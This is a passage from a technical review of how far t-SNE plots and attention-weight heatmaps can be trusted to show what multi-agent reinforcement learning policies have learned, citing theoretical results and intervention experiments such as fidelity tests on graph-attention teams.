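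The points of each cluster then contract exponentially into a small ball. The theorem does not rule out two clusters contracting to the same place, although Linderman and Steinerberger argue that random initialization makes this extremely unlikely.

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that the clusters also stay apart. In what they call a full visualization, every point is at least twice as close to all members of its own cluster as to any point outside it. t-SNE produces one with a probability of at least 99% if four conditions hold: distances within each cluster are nearly equal, the clusters are well separated, no cluster has less than a tenth of the average size, and there are enough points. "Well separated" means that for points $x_i$ and $x_j$ in different clusters,

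$$\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 \ge (1 + \gamma \log n)\,\max(b, b')$$

where *b* and *b′* are typical squared distances inside the two clusters. The number $\gamma$ is a tolerance. No squared distance inside a cluster may be below $b/(1+\gamma)$, and each point must have slightly more than half of its cluster within a squared distance of *b*.

This result is impressive because the clusters may overlap heavily. Points from a standard bell-curve distribution in *d* dimensions lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from its centre, but the result only requires the centres of two such clusters to be about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring logarithmic factors. For vectors of 128 numbers, the points lie about 11.3 from their centre, and the centres need to be only about 3.4 apart.

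Most plots of agents, however, have too few points for either theorem to apply. Arora and colleagues' theorem requires $\alpha$ to be much larger than $k^2\sqrt{n}\log n$ and much smaller than $n$, where $k$ is the number of clusters. Even if $\alpha$ only had to lie between these two values, three clusters would require about 6,000 points and twelve clusters about 5 million. ACORM's plots have ten units per moment, and the cooking plot has 1,728 points for twelve partners. Linderman and Steinerberger's condition on the step size also fails for small datasets at the common settings $\alpha = 12$ and $h = 200$. The sum is about $1/n$, so the middle term is about $2400/n$, which is below 0.9 only when $n$ is more than about 2,700. The clusters in these plots may still be real, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

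In *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after careful tuning. Linderman and Steinerberger's guarantee can fail for crescent-shaped clusters, because two points at opposite ends of a crescent are far apart and so have a tiny $p_{ij}$ even though they belong together. Even the handwritten digits that Linderman and Steinerberger used as a real-life example violate their assumption. A plot of agents that shows no clusters is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

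### From the plot back to the data

The theorem by Arora and colleagues suggests a problem with the converse inference, from clusters in the plot to clusters in the data. With 10,000 points and $\gamma = 0.001$, squared distances between clusters need to be only about 0.9% larger than those within them. Such data has a silhouette score of about 0.005, which is practically zero. In a full visualization, each point's average distance to its own cluster is at most half its average distance to any other cluster, so the plot's silhouette score is at least 0.5.

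Bergam and colleagues trace this exaggeration to a property that Lee and Verleysen had described in 2011, called shift invariance: adding the same constant *C* to every squared distance does not change the plot. To see why, write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$. After the change, the probability that *i* picks *j* as its neighbour is

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\; e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$$

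The factor that contains *C* cancels for every width $\sigma_i$, so the search for the width that gives the chosen perplexity has the same result as before. The rest of the algorithm uses only the resulting probabilities, so every possible layout has the same loss as before.

A dataset whose squared distances are all larger by $C$ always exists. It can be built by adding one new coordinate for each point, equal to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that point and 0 for all others. Any two points then differ by $\sqrt{C/2}$ in two of the new coordinates, which adds $C/2 + C/2 = C$ to their squared distance.

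Four points are enough to show the effect. Suppose they form two pairs, with a distance of 1 within each pair and 3 across pairs. Each point has a silhouette score of $(3-1)/3 = 0.67$. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to $\sqrt{101} = 10.05$ and $\sqrt{109} = 10.44$, and lowers the silhouette score to 0.04. With $\sigma_i = 1$, t-SNE assigns a probability of 0.96 to each point's partner and 0.02 to each of the other two points, both before and after the change. In the best layout for both cases, each pair collapses into a single dot and the two dots lie 7.3 units apart. This plot has a silhouette score of 1, the highest possible value.

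Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset with a given grouping, and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original's but for which t-SNE has exactly the same solutions at every perplexity. They built an impostor for measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE plot was nearly indistinguishable from that of the real cells.

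Linderman and Steinerberger had written that if t-SNE shows *k* clusters at suitable settings, the data contain exactly *k* clusters. The later result is consistent with this because Linderman and Steinerberger start from clustered data and define a cluster by its $p_{ij}$ values, which are the same for the impostor as for the original. By that definition, the impostor is as well clustered as the original.

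A wide gap between agents in a t-SNE plot therefore doesn't establish that their internal vectors differ greatly, though readers often infer this. A small difference between the vectors can still matter, because the later layers of a policy can magnify a 4% difference in distance or discard a tenfold one.

### When all distances are nearly equal

Shift invariance also makes t-SNE unstable. Shrinking the vectors behind a plot and then adding a constant to all their squared distances, to bring them close to 1, does not change the plot. Datasets whose squared distances all lie between 0.99 and 1.01 can therefore produce every plot that t-SNE can produce for the same number of points. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 points at nearly equal distances, where changes of at most 1% gave very different plots.

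Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, prove that if more than three points are all exactly the same distance apart, the layout that minimizes the t-SNE loss puts them all in the same place, so the plot contains no information. They prove nearly the same for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, if the bandwidth $\sigma_i$ is fixed rather than set from a perplexity.

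Li and Mossel also consider a sphere without a thin band around its equator, which leaves two separate caps. Their theorem still predicts that nearly all points end up in a tiny region, whereas the theorem by Arora and colleagues suggests two visible clusters. Both can be true, since the tiny region may look like two clusters when enlarged. The predictions may also differ because Arora and colleagues describe the layout after early exaggeration, while Li and Mossel describe the best final layout. Li and Mossel's experiments mostly support the first explanation. Even in the enlarged picture, most points have a close neighbour that was not close in the data.

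Internal vectors could fall into this range if they contain a lot of noise. Independent noise with standard deviation *s* in each of 128 numbers adds about $256s^2$ to every squared distance, and this amount typically varies by only $32s^2$. If the noise is large compared with the differences between agents, all distances will be similar. The plot cannot show whether this applies to a trained team, so it has to be tested empirically. Authors could help readers by reporting the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest.

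Adding a single point to high-dimensional data can remove the clusters from its t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian distributions in 2,000 dimensions, and the plot showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the mean of all the others, the clusters disappeared. If the distributions have a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, two points from the same cluster are about 63 apart, but every point is only about 45 from its cluster's centre. When the two centres are close together, the added point is therefore the nearest neighbour of nearly all the others. By a rough calculation, at perplexity 30 more than half of each point's neighbour weight would fall on the added point.

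A plot of agents' hidden states might contain such a point by accident. Recurrent networks usually start an episode with a hidden state of all zeros, which could lie near the middle of the states that follow. This is a guess, but researchers could check it by leaving out the first step of each episode and running t-SNE again.

### Outliers and rare failures

t-SNE is a poor tool for finding the rare episode in which an agent behaves very differently, which matters to people judging whether a team is safe. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier's separation as the width of the empty strip between it and the other points, divided by the diameter of those other points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). They prove that in a finished t-SNE plot this ratio is at most about 3.27, plus a term that vanishes as the number of points grows. A vector that lies 1,000 diameters from the rest can therefore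 appear only about three diameters away.

This is because each point distributes a total weight of one among its neighbours, however far away they are. An outlier's $p_{ij}$ therefore sum to at least $1/(2n)$. The sum of its $q_{ij}$ shrinks as it moves away from the other points in the plot, so beyond a certain distance attraction exceeds repulsion and pulls the point back.

In the experiments, the number rarely exceeded 0.2, and some outliers landed in the middle of the other points. Bergam and colleagues also plotted 5,050 financial transactions, of which 50 were fraudulent. t-SNE mixed the frauds with the ordinary transactions, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate.

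We can infer fairly safely that a rare team failure may not stand out in a t-SNE plot either. Suppose that five of several thousand plotted moments show an agent attacking the wrong target, and that their vectors are far from all the others. With a perplexity of 30, t-SNE cannot put all of a failure's neighbour weight on the other four failures, because four neighbours allow a perplexity of at most 4. The rest of the weight must go to ordinary moments, which pulls the failures towards them. Listing the vectors farthest from their nearest ordinary neighbour would be a better way to look for failures.

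### Ten agents are very few points

Li and Mossel prove that the best layout of *n* points puts them all in the same place if the perplexity is at least *n* − 1. A plot of the ten units on MMM2 at a single moment meets this condition at any perplexity of nine or more, which includes the common setting of 30. Software may still draw scattered points, because its search for $\sigma_i$ stops at a large but finite value and plotting programs enlarge any small remaining differences to fill the frame.

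Lower settings have a different problem. Arora and colleagues argue that a sensible perplexity is roughly the size of the expected clusters. If the squad's hidden states cluster by unit type, the clusters contain seven Marines, two Marauders and one Medivac, and no single setting suits all three. At perplexity 5, a Marauder's near neighbours must include several Marines or the Medivac. At perplexity 2, a Marine's near neighbours include only about two of the other six Marines, so the plot can split the seven into small groups that don't reflect real differences between them. This is an inference from the definition of perplexity, since no theorem covers groups this small.

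With only ten agents, t-SNE is also unnecessary. The 45 pairwise distances between their vectors fit in a small table, and t-SNE uses no other information from the vectors.

### Time steps form strands

When researchers pool the time steps of a battle to get more points, each unit's hidden states can form a strand. The experiments closest to this case use a straight line.

Linderman and Steinerberger found that t-SNE with default settings tangles such a line. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, repeated the experiment with 2,000 points and a perplexity of 5. The line broke into many pieces, and the locations of the breaks depended on the points' starting arrangement. A random start gave a slightly lower loss than a PCA start, although the PCA start preserved the line better, so authors cannot rely on the loss to choose the more accurate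 plot. Haridas and Murray also plotted a square grid of 400 points from nine random starts. In two of the plots, the grid twisted and split into two well-separated parts.

They also offer a partial explanation, which depends on two conjectures they have not yet proved. For data with perfect rotational symmetry, they show that the cost has infinitely many distinct critical points, which are layouts where the algorithm has no direction to move in. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) describes t-SNE's theoretical properties as poorly understood and reports that researchers have observed, among other effects, clusters that are not in the data.

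If t-SNE breaks a straight line into pieces, it can presumably do the same to the path of a hidden state through a battle, though this is also an inference, because a real path bends and has uneven steps. A reader could mistake the pieces for distinct phases such as "approach", "attack" and "retreat", because each piece would contain consecutive moments and so match some stretch of the battle. M2I2's plot shows vectors from the search apart from vectors from the fight, and this gap may be an artifact of the same kind.

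Researchers can check in two ways whether a break in a t-SNE plot is artificial. They can run t-SNE from several random starts and see whether the breaks come at the same time steps. They can also directly graph the distance between each hidden state and the next. A real change of phase should appear as a jump in this distance, but an artificial break will not.

### Comparison with PCA and UMAP

PCA and UMAP share some of these problems.

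| | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant added to all squared distances | Only the scale of each axis changes | Solutions stay identical | Similar clusters in different positions |
| One point added at the mean of two high-dimensional clusters | Little change | Clusters can disappear | Smaller effect |
| Distant outliers | Stay distant | Move close, often to the edge of a cluster | Move close, often inside a cluster |

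The first row may be surprising, because researchers sometimes recommend PCA as the trustworthy alternative. Adding *C* to every squared distance adds the same amount of variation to every principal direction, so it does not change which direction comes first. In the four-point example, the first axis still separates the two pairs. However, PCA, unlike t-SNE, also gives the share of the total variance that each axis accounts for, which reveals the change. The first axis's share falls from 89% to 37%, compared with 33% for an even split among the three axes.

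PCA's main weakness is that it can hide clusters. When Arora and colleagues plotted ten overlapping clusters, t-SNE separated them but PCA merged them into one cloud. If ten cluster centres are all equally far apart, their differences spread evenly over nine directions, and a plane can show only two-ninths of that variation. Three centres always fit in a plane, though, so PCA has a fair chance of showing the three groups that ACORM uses by default. If a paper's t-SNE plot shows three distinct groups of role vectors and PCA doesn't, the paper should explain why.

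Agreement between t-SNE and another method is not always independent evidence. Linderman and Steinerberger show that t-SNE's early phase closely resembles spectral clustering, a standard way of grouping data, and they warn against using one to confirm the other. UMAP is also too similar to t-SNE to be a good check. In Bergam and colleagues' experiments, it was as unstable as t-SNE when all distances between data points were nearly equal.

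### No flat picture can show every neighbourhood

Some distortion is unavoidable whatever the method. Suppose "close" means less than some fixed distance apart, and a Medivac's internal vector is close to those of six other units, no two of which are close to each other. This is easy to arrange in 128 dimensions but impossible on a page, because at least two of the six points would lie within 60 degrees of each other as seen from the Medivac's point, which would make them close to each other.

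Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, represent a dataset as a graph that links neighbouring points. They consider pictures in which all neighbours are closer together than some threshold and all other pairs are at least that far apart. They prove that, for nearly all graphs, the number of dimensions such a picture needs grows in proportion to the number of points. By their formula, two dimensions are already too few for nearly all graphs with about 50 points.

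"Nearly all graphs" refers to graphs in which every pair of points is equally likely to be linked or not, so it does not mean nearly all data that researchers collect. Internal vectors are much more orderly. But Snoeck and colleagues also prove weaker versions for graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours, and for graphs with pronounced clusters. The required dimension then grows much more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of points. They see no conflict with the guarantees for t-SNE, because a plot can separate whole clusters correctly while misplacing neighbours within them. In a plot of agents, two Marines side by side in a clump therefore need not have similar hidden states.

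### The case for t-SNE

The impostor datasets preserve the order of the distances. If Marine 3 is the nearest neighbour of Marine 5 in the original, it still is in the impostor. Shift invariance therefore doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know which units are most alike, and not by how much.

The same property can be useful. Independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and that amount doesn't affect the t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues used t-SNE to plot two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, the distances became more similar, but the plots hardly changed. If a researcher wants to find the two clusters, t-SNE has removed the noise and kept the signal. But it will enlarge a trivial difference between agents in the same way.

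Many researchers use PCA to reduce the number of dimensions before they run t-SNE. This reduces the problem because PCA discards many of the directions that hold the added constant, so the invariance is no longer exact. But with 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues could still construct datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores.

De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) give the fullest defence of such plots in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 specialists. They accept that the plots distort the data, but compare them to microscopes and telescopes, which reveal things that nobody thought to look for. Their own plots have exposed wrong labels, duplicated samples and clusters of retracted papers. They also point out that clustering algorithms attract less criticism, even though these also require subjective choices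 and can distort data more, since they reduce each point to a group number. ACORM's K-means groups have the same weaknesses.

De Bodt and colleagues write that researchers should use confirmatory methods to test any hypothesis that a t-SNE plot suggests. They also value the plots for transparency, because readers rarely download a dataset but can examine a picture. For a team of agents, readers gain more from plots of many moments and several random starts than from a plot of one chosen moment.

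## Controlled tests of attention weights against model behaviour

Because attention weights are part of a network's computation, researchers can overwrite them and see whether the output changes. They first did this with text classifiers, in a dispute that began in 2019 over whether attention weights explain a network's output. Those classifiers are now outdated, but the tests also work on teams of agents.

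### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained networks to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. In most of these networks, a recurrent encoder reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. An attention module weights these states and adds them up, and a final layer turns the sum into an answer. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights explain the answer, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the answer.

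They compared the weights with two such measures. The gradient shows how much the output responds to a tiny change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when the word is deleted. They compared rankings of the words using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

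Across tasks, the average τ between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and between attention weights and leave-one-out scores from 0.05 to 0.44. The average τ with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when the encoder processed each word separately instead of processing the whole text together.

Jain and Wallace concede that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth either, and that most words in a long text hardly matter, so their importance ranking is largely noise. They reply that this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. That agreement was on average more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out scores.

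Jain and Wallace next changed the attention weights. One network gave a negative film review a 1% chance of being positive, and its heatmap highlighted the word "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" instead and produced the same 1%. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. For thousands of other texts, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights placed on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to that maximum.

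The result was different for hospital records. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in such a record are enough to show whether the patient has the disease.

### Removing the most-attended sentence

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested influence more directly by setting an input's attention weight to zero and rescaling the others to add up to one. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Their networks sorted documents into five or ten classes. In one design, the last attention module typically combines ten or fewer sentences, which is about the size of the MMM2 squad.

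One experiment removed the sentence with the highest weight from each document and, separately, a random sentence. In 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the predicted class. In about 8% to 12%, only removing the top sentence changed it, and in about 1% to 3%, only removing the random one did. The weights therefore carry information about influence. When the random sentence had the larger effect on the output probabilities, its weight was usually almost as high as the top weight. But even when the top weight was higher by 0.4, the two removals often had nearly the same small effect.

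Removing a sentence can fail to change the predicted class because other sentences repeat its information. For example, a question about sports may mention sports in every sentence. Serrano and Smith therefore also removed inputs one after another, from the highest attention weight down, until the predicted class changed. If the weights rank the inputs well, this should take few removals. They compared this order with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every network with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

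The results depended heavily on the type of encoder. With recurrent encoders, the predicted class often changed only after a large share of the inputs had been removed. It changed much sooner when each word's vector depended only on its near neighbours, and sooner still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked inputs about as well as gradients did, or better.

This is probably because a recurrent encoder spreads information across the text, so the hidden state at "waste" also contains information about the rest of the review. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, give the same explanation and propose training changes that keep each hidden state close to its own word. One adds the word's own vector to the hidden state, and another penalises the distance between the two. They report that such changes make attention a more credible explanation of recurrent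 networks.

Heatmaps of attention over agents can have this problem even without a recurrent encoder. A Medivac observes the health of nearby Marines, so its vector may contain information about a wounded Marine. A high weight on the Medivac could then be due mostly to the Marine's injury.

### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, but a trained module uses the same parameters for all texts and may be unable to produce those weights. A film review has 179 words on average and the prediction is a single number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights produce the same prediction, as the algebra of weights and values also suggests.

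Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second network, which they called an adversary, to copy the first network's predictions with different weights. Its loss for each text was

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where *a* is the adversary and *b* the original network. TVD is the total variation distance, which for two classes is simply the difference between the predicted probabilities. A larger λ pushes the weights further apart. On film reviews, one adversary reached a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41 while its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average. Whole networks can therefore reach nearly the same predictions with clearly different weights, though for most tasks Jain and Wallace's search had greatly exaggerated how easy this is.

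Tutek and Šnajder doubt that much can be concluded from the adversary, because it has to repeat the original network's mistakes, which may force it to rely on the same words.

The most useful parts of the reply are two simpler checks. In one, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a recurrent network with all attention weights fixed at the same value. In the other, they trained a simple network that processes each word separately and uses attention weights supplied from elsewhere instead of learning its own. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of the network's positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it finds.

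| Task | Recurrent, learned weights | Recurrent, equal weights | Simple, equal weights | Simple, recurrent network's weights | Simple, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short film comments | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

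On two further tasks, involving news articles and newsgroup posts, equal weights lowered the score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Iqbal and Sha ran the same check on their multi-agent critic, which needed selective attention on Rover-Tower but not on the navigation task.

The simple network did better with the recurrent network's attention weights than with equal weights on all four tasks, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three of them. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. Of the four claims, this supports the one about encoding. The result does not show that the recurrent network's answer depended on those words, because the improvement occurred in a different network.

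Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the original network with eight random seeds. The attention weights hardly changed on short comments about films, but they varied widely for patients without diabetes, even with no adversary.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept heatmaps as plausible explanations, but concede that their results should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation", so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

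### Where the dispute stands

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) later raised an objection that neither side had examined. Attention weights are never negative, so a high weight cannot show whether an input counted for or against the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues removed the most-attended input, which should have made the network less confident if that input had supported the answer. Often the network became more confident. Raw attention was among the worst of the nine explanation methods they tested, and multiplying the weights by their gradients helped a great deal. Attention weights in agents are ambiguous in the same way. For example, one of Motokawa and Sugawara's agents attended to a competitor and moved away from it.

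*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side of the debate. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect. They propose "efficient attention", which keeps only the effective components of the attention weights, and report that it gives minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for a transformer's output in tasks that require context. Their defence does not extend to the usual heatmap, which displays the raw weights.

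The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) concludes that attention provides a "partial but valuable explanatory signal" when researchers test it by intervention. Its preferred intervention is to remove a whole attention head and measure the effect on performance. Kadem and Zheng also warn that two components may do the same job, so that removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large one. Tests on teams of agents would have the same problem. If two scouts report the same enemy to an agent, removing one scout's message may not change the agent's behaviour even though it relies on the report.

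Researchers therefore now argue about which tests a particular heatmap has to pass, rather than whether attention explains a network. This change seems right, since the same module can pass on one task and fail on another.

### A direct test on teams

Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, ran such tests on teams of three, four and five agents. The agents' policies are graph attention networks, in which the agents are the nodes of a graph and messages travel along its links. Each agent turns its own observation into a vector and sends it to all the others. A single attention layer combines the vectors, including the agent's own, and a final network turns the result into an action. The attention layer is part of the acting policy, unlike those in MAAC, Qatten and ACORM.

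Communication is useful in all three tasks because the agents cannot see one another. In navigation, each agent must reach its own goal without colliding. In the passage task, the team must get through a narrow gap in a wall and return to formation on the other side. In discovery, at least two agents must meet at a landmark they can sense only at close range.

Kailas and colleagues compared three ways of explaining a policy's output at a given moment. Each method produces a mask, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every link between agents. The simplest method uses the attention weights as the mask. GNNExplainer searches for the mask that preserves the most information about the output. GraphMask turns each link either on or off and searches for the smallest set of active links that keeps the output nearly unchanged.

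To score a mask, they ran the policy again with altered links. Let $F(G)$ be the output with all links intact, $F(S)$ the output with each link reduced to its mask value, and $F(G \setminus S)$ the output with each link reduced to one minus that value. The fidelity scores are

$$\text{Fid}_+ = |F(G) - F(G \setminus S)|, \qquad \text{Fid}_- = |F(G) - F(S)|, \qquad \text{Fid}_\Delta = \text{Fid}_+ - \text{Fid}_-$$

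Positive fidelity ($\text{Fid}_+$) measures how much removing the important links changes the output, so a high value means the explanation is necessary. Negative fidelity ($\text{Fid}_-$) measures how much keeping only those links changes the output, so a low value means the explanation is sufficient. Delta fidelity ($\text{Fid}_\Delta$) is positive fidelity minus negative fidelity, so it is highest when the explanation is both necessary and sufficient. If the output is 1.0 with all links, 0.9 with the important links alone and 0.3 with the remaining links alone, the three scores are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6.

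The fourth score, unfaithfulness, compares the probabilities that the policy assigns to different actions:

$$\text{Unfaithfulness} = 1 - \exp\big(-D_{\text{KL}}(F(G)\,\|\,F(S))\big)$$

This score is 0 if the explanation alone reproduces these probabilities exactly, and it approaches 1 as the two sets of probabilities diverge. A divergence of 0.1 gives a score of 0.10, and a divergence of 2 gives 0.86. All four scores come from interventions on the acting policy, so they are evidence about the third claim, that the policy uses the information.

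Kailas and colleagues ran 50 episodes per condition and averaged the scores over all time steps. For policies with ordinary training, GNNExplainer, a purpose-built explanation method, tended to have the highest delta fidelity, followed by raw attention weights and then GraphMask. On unfaithfulness, attention was slightly better than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size and slightly worse in the other four.

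### A metric that favours concentrated weights

Attention's deficit in delta fidelity may partly come from the metric. Attention weights sum to 1, so with five agents an even share is 0.2. Used as a mask, these weights cut every link to a fifth of its strength, while the complementary mask (one minus each weight) keeps four fifths. GNNExplainer's mask values don't have to sum to 1, so they can all be close to 1.

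A simple case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the mask multiplies each message, every message is the number 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the messages. Then

$$F(G) = \sum_j \alpha_j = 1, \qquad F(S) = \sum_j \alpha_j^2, \qquad F(G \setminus S) = 1 - \sum_j \alpha_j^2$$

and delta fidelity is $2\sum_j \alpha_j^2 - 1$. Five equal weights score −0.6, while a single weight of 1 scores +1. In both cases the weights correctly state how much each agent contributed. Real policies are more complicated, but the example suggests that delta fidelity can penalise attention for being spread out even when the weights are accurate.

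Researchers could avoid the problem by cutting the entire link to the most-attended teammate, rescaling the other weights as Serrano and Smith did, and comparing the effect with that of cutting a random link.

### Training with an entropy penalty

Kailas and colleagues also trained policies to concentrate their attention, by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda H(\alpha)$$

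Here $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the loss of PPO, a standard method for training policies, and *H* is the entropy of the attention weights, a quantity Iqbal and Sha also calculated. For five agents, equal weights have an entropy of 1.61, while one weight of 0.9 and four of 0.025 have an entropy of 0.46. The factor λ was 10 for navigation and 50 for the other two tasks.

With the penalty, the attention weights became the best of the three explanations on both delta fidelity and unfaithfulness. GNNExplainer's results were mixed. GraphMask improved on unfaithfulness but not on delta fidelity, where its sufficiency improved but its necessity worsened.

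Kailas and colleagues support the penalty with a calculation. They measure the distance between an explanation and its remainder as

$$D(\alpha) = \sum_{i,j} |2\alpha_{ij} - 1|$$

and show that equal weights give the smallest possible value. They conclude that lower entropy widens the distance, but this holds only in part. As long as none of an agent's weights exceeds one half, its share of the sum is always *N* − 2 for a team of *N*. With five agents, both equal weights and the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) give 3, although the entropy falls from 1.61 to 0.69. The distance grows only when a single teammate gets more than half the weight. That a larger distance produces better explanations is a hypothesis, which their experiments support but do not prove.

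The better scores probably have two causes. An agent that gives nearly all its weight to one teammate may depend less on the others, so a heatmap with one dark cell describes it more accurately. But the metric also gives higher scores to concentrated weights, as in the simple case above. The published scores do not separate the two effects.

The paper reports "little to no" loss of task performance. Each table cell gives the average without the penalty, then with it.

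| Task | Agents | Reward | Success rate | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 3 | 2.32 → 2.29 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 48 → 49 |
| Navigation | 4 | 3.05 → 3.03 | 0.96 → 0.94 | 61 → 64 |
| Navigation | 5 | 4.75 → 4.64 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 201 → 176 |
| Passage | 3 | 54.5 → 55.6 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 45 → 49 |
| Passage | 4 | 44.5 → 32.1 | 0.69 → 1.00 | 120 → 120 |
| Passage | 5 | 37.9 → 33.2 | 0.91 → 0.99 | 85 → 100 |
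| Discovery | 3 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.87 | 112 → 145 |
| Discovery | 4 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 0.99 → 0.95 | 95 → 135 |
| Discovery | 5 | 0.92 → 0.95 | 0.92 → 0.95 | 113 → 109 |

This is a fair summary for navigation but too generous for the other tasks. In the passage task with four agents, more agents reached their goals with the penalty, but the reward fell by more than a quarter, and the share of episodes without a collision between agents fell from 0.58 to 0.32. In discovery, teams of three and four took about 30% and 40% longer, respectively, with the penalty. Episode lengths vary so much that these slowdowns could be due to chance. For four agents, the difference is 40 steps, with a standard error of about 22. The paper doesn't mention repeated training runs, so some of the improvements and declines may come from the random seed.

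The penalty also produces a new policy, so it cannot show whether an existing team's heatmap is faithful. It can help researchers who are about to train a team and want readable heatmaps.

Kailas and colleagues also ran the trained navigation policies with up to three extra agents. Attention's advantage over GNNExplainer shrank as the team size moved further from the one used in training, and GNNExplainer sometimes did better. Even these teams had at most eight agents, fewer than the ten in the MMM2 squad.

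The most important limit is probably that there is only one attention layer. An agent's vector contains only its own observation when it reaches that layer, so a weight on teammate *j* refers to what *j* observed. If the agents exchanged messages twice, each vector in the second round would already contain information from the whole team, and the weights could be as hard to interpret as those over a recurrent encoder. Cutting a link also shows only that an agent uses some information from a teammate. Identifying that information requires tests that change the message's content.

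### A change that attention maps did not reveal

*STAR* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) shows that a network's dependence on an object can change while its attention map hardly changes. The experiment tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It involved a single robot, not a team.

They covered the object that the robot had to handle with the average colour of the image, and measured how much the hidden state *h* at a given layer changed:

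$$\text{object awareness} = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{covered}} - h_{\text{original}} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{original}} \rVert}$$

In a model called π0.5, this score rose through the early and middle layers but fell in the last ones, just before the model produces the movement. To counteract this, STAR changes what the final third of the layers add to the hidden state. Each of these layers normally adds an update $\Delta h^k$. STAR adds a running average instead:

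$$m^k = \beta\, m^{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\Delta h^k$$

The number β depends on how steadily the robot is moving. No weights in the model change, and STAR does not edit the attention maps.

At the last layer, object awareness rose 55%, from 0.056 to 0.087. Covering a background area of similar size, or the same number of scattered pixels, had a smaller effect, so the score doesn't just reflect damage to the image. The gradient of the robot's action was also more concentrated on the object. But the attention maps looked almost the same with and without STAR, and the share of attention on the object barely changed in any layer.

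This is partly expected, since STAR acts on the hidden states directly. Still, the altered hidden states feed into the attention calculations of later layers, so the maps could have changed. A reader who compared only the heatmaps would have concluded that the two versions treated the object the same way.

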